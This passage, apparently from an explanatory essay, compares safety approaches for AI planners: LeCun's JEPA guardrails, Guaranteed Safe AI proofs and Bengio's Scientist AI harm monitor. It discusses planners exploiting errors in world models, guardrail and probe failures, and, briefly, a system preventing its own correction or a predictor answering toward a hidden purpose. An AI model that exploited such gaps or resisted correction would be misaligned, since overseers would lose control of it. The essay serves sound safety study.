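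The frozen network may be wrong about situations unlike those in its training clips, and the critic, which estimates future costs, may be wrong about plans unlike those the system has tried. The planner is likely to find these errors, just as planners find errors in world models. Byrnes considers penalizing unfamiliar plans, but thinks the obvious ways of doing so would also stop the system from learning and inventing, which are the reasons for building it.

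A defender of LeCun could reply that engineers rarely solve every safety problem in advance. Commenters on *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an online essay about the 2022 paper, describe his approach as building a system, observing its faults and adding safeguards. Engineers developed MPC this way too. But refinery operators could always switch off a faulty controller. Byrnes worries about a system that can prevent its own correction, so he thinks the cost function should come before the rest of the project.

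### Proving that a system is safe

Other researchers would keep more of control engineering's rigor than LeCun does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components: a mathematical world model of how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. Where certainty is impossible, the proof could set an upper bound on the probability of harm.

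The tank shows how this works. Suppose the model says that the tank loses at least 0.5 degrees per step, and the specification says that the temperature must never exceed 62. The verifier approves any controller that never adds more heat than 62.5 minus the present temperature, because

```
next temperature  ≤  present − 0.5 + (62.5 − present)  =  62
```

Any controller that obeys the rule is equally safe, even a neural network that nobody understands. But if someone insulates the tank and the loss falls to 0.2 degrees, the model no longer describes the tank, and the temperature can reach 62.3 degrees even though the proof is still valid for the model.

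Dalrymple and his co-authors therefore rely heavily on the world model. They rank models by how much assurance each provides. Black-box simulators are near the bottom, models that human experts have audited are higher, and models that follow provably from the laws of physics are higher still. Dalrymple also led a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency to develop the approach for uses such as balancing an electricity grid. Like a refinery, a grid has known physics, measurable limits and a fixed list of controls.

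### A predictor that doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that predicts but has no goals. It would have a world model that generates theories to explain the data, and a second part that answers questions by weighing those theories. In MPC terms, it keeps the functions f and g but discards the cost function and the optimizer. The paper is a research plan, and later in 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to carry it out.

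One proposed use is as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the probability was too high. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examines how cautious the estimate should be. Suppose the data give one theory a probability of 90 percent and another 10 percent. Under the first, an action has a 0.1 percent chance of causing harm, and under the second it has a 30 percent chance:

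```
average over the theories:      0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3  =  0.031
worst theory still plausible:   0.3
```

With a limit of 5 percent, the average would allow the action and the cautious rule would block it. The cautious rule remains safe if the second theory is true. It fails if the true theory isn't among those considered, and it blocks nearly every action if many alarming theories remain plausible.

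Bengio and his colleagues hope that more computing power would make the predictor safer. Given the data and a starting set of beliefs, each question has one correct probability, so a better predictor has less freedom to choose an answer that serves a hidden purpose. However, this argument fails when the answer affects the outcome, as with a forecast that could cause or prevent a bank run. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking the predictor what would happen if nobody saw its answer, but that may not be what the user needs to know.

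Removing the optimizer also helps only if nobody adds one back. If a company asks the system to forecast the profit from 10,000 plans and carries out the one with the highest forecast, it has built a predictor-plus-optimizer system with its own staff in the loop, and model exploitation is again a risk.

The three proposals use the forecast differently:

| | LeCun's design | Guaranteed Safe AI | Scientist AI |
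|---|---|---|---|
| Source of forecasts | A learned model | A model that experts can audit, or better | Many theories, weighted by the evidence |
| What chooses actions | A search for the lowest cost | Any system that passes verification | People, or an agent that it can block |
| What safety depends on | Guardrail objectives | A specification and a proof | An honest estimate of the chance of harm |

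### Guardrails in a learned representation

A JEPA's state has no labelled variables such as temperature, so a guardrail needs another network to translate that state into something people care about.

Maes and colleagues tested how well this works by training small networks to read physical quantities from several models' representations. In a simulation where an arm moves a cube, the estimates from LeWorldModel had a correlation of 0.998 with the gripper's true position, but only 0.39 with the speed of the joints. None of the three models they compared represented the cube's orientation well. A designer could therefore write a guardrail that keeps the gripper out of a certain area, but one that limits the arm's speed or keeps a cup upright would be unreliable.

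These correlations were measured on ordinary recorded images, and a planner may find unusual states where the probe is wrong. ReGuard, a learned safety filter, was tested on a harder version of this task and missed many dangerous actions.

A JEPA may also leave out information that a guardrail requires. LeCun and Manyika discuss the gas laws, which predict pressure from temperature and volume while ignoring individual molecules. This works well for pressure, but sometimes the hard-to-predict detail matters most, such as whether a child is about to run into the road. If the encoder discards that detail, no guardrail computed from the representation can account for it.

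Another difficulty is that LeCun wants the guardrails to stay fixed while the system keeps learning. If the seventh number in the representation measures the distance to the nearest person today, further training could change what it measures, and a fixed guardrail would still treat it as that distance. V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA would avoid this because their encoders stay frozen while the world model trains. Freezing the encoders also keeps the representation from improving. Guaranteed Safe AI avoids the problem by defining harm using variables that people have chosen, but people then have to build a model that uses those variables. A Scientist AI would answer questions about harm in ordinary language, so its users would depend on it interpreting "harm" as they do.

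### Testing the model where nobody has been

V-JEPA 2-AC worked without further training in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. In this respect it is better than a refinery model, which engineers have to fit to each plant. But the researchers had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked well, because the model has to infer from the camera image which direction a command will move the arm.

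RoboJEPA provides the best evidence so far that developers can predict a world model's quality. Zholus and colleagues fitted a curve to the forecast errors of models with up to 2 billion parameters, and used it to predict the errors of models with 4 and 8 billion. The predictions were off by less than 1 percent on average. On simple simulated tasks, models with lower forecast error also planned better.

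The connection was much weaker when an obstacle blocked the direct path. A model with 300 million parameters did better than one with a billion, although larger models generally forecast more accurately. The researchers had trained the models to forecast only two steps from their own predictions. When they trained them on ten steps, performance again improved steadily with computing power. But the fitted curves level off well above zero error, and the researchers say RoboJEPA is close to that level with its current training and data.

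These forecast errors are averages over new scenes of a familiar kind, while LeCun's guardrails depend on the errors in the plans that the optimizer selects. Guaranteed Safe AI would require a bound on the error before anyone used the system, so it might never permit a system to be used for many tasks. A Scientist AI could report that an answer is uncertain, but its estimate of that uncertainty might be inaccurate in new conditions because its theories could share a mistake, as the ensemble's predictors did on the Wall task.

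### Whether separate modules make faults visible

*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* argues that LeCun's design would be much easier to inspect than a single large network. The planner forecasts the states its actions would lead to, so developers could check a plan for catastrophes before the system carries it out. They could also test the world model separately from the objectives. Byrnes, too, thinks it matters that developers know which part of the system holds the model and which holds the values.

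Commenters on the essay doubt that the modules' labels will stay accurate. If developers train the modules together, the world model may learn to favour certain actions as well as predict their results. LeCun's 2022 design also includes a configurator that adjusts all the other modules, including the cost module, but the paper says little about how it would work. Even if each module does its job, the essay predicts that most safety-relevant behaviour will come from how the modules interact, so developers would still need to test the whole system extensively.

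The first obstacle to reading a plan is that the forecast is a list of numbers. Researchers can train a decoder to turn it into pictures, but the pictures may mislead. LeWorldModel's decoded forecasts show the layout of the scene but lose details such as the angle of the gripper. RoboJEPA's decoder produces four video frames for each one that the world model forecasts, so the motion in between comes from the decoder. A safety inspector who watched the video could approve a smooth, harmless movement that the planner never forecast.

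Testing modules separately can help locate a fault. LeWorldModel plans worse than a rival model, PLDM, on a simple navigation task, although probes recover the agent's position equally well from both. Maes and colleagues conclude that the fault probably lies in the forecasts or the search rather than the representation. But the researchers first noticed that the complete system had failed, as with the faulty position labels on the Wall task.

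A world model can also be used to detect events that don't match its forecast. Maes and colleagues tested this by suddenly moving objects to random places, and LeWorldModel's forecast error rose sharply in all three simulations. When they changed an object's colour, the rise was not statistically significant. A robot that relied on this error as an alarm might notice that a machine had suddenly moved across the room but miss a warning light that had turned from green to red. The alarm also works only after the robot has acted, which is soon enough if the robot can undo the action.
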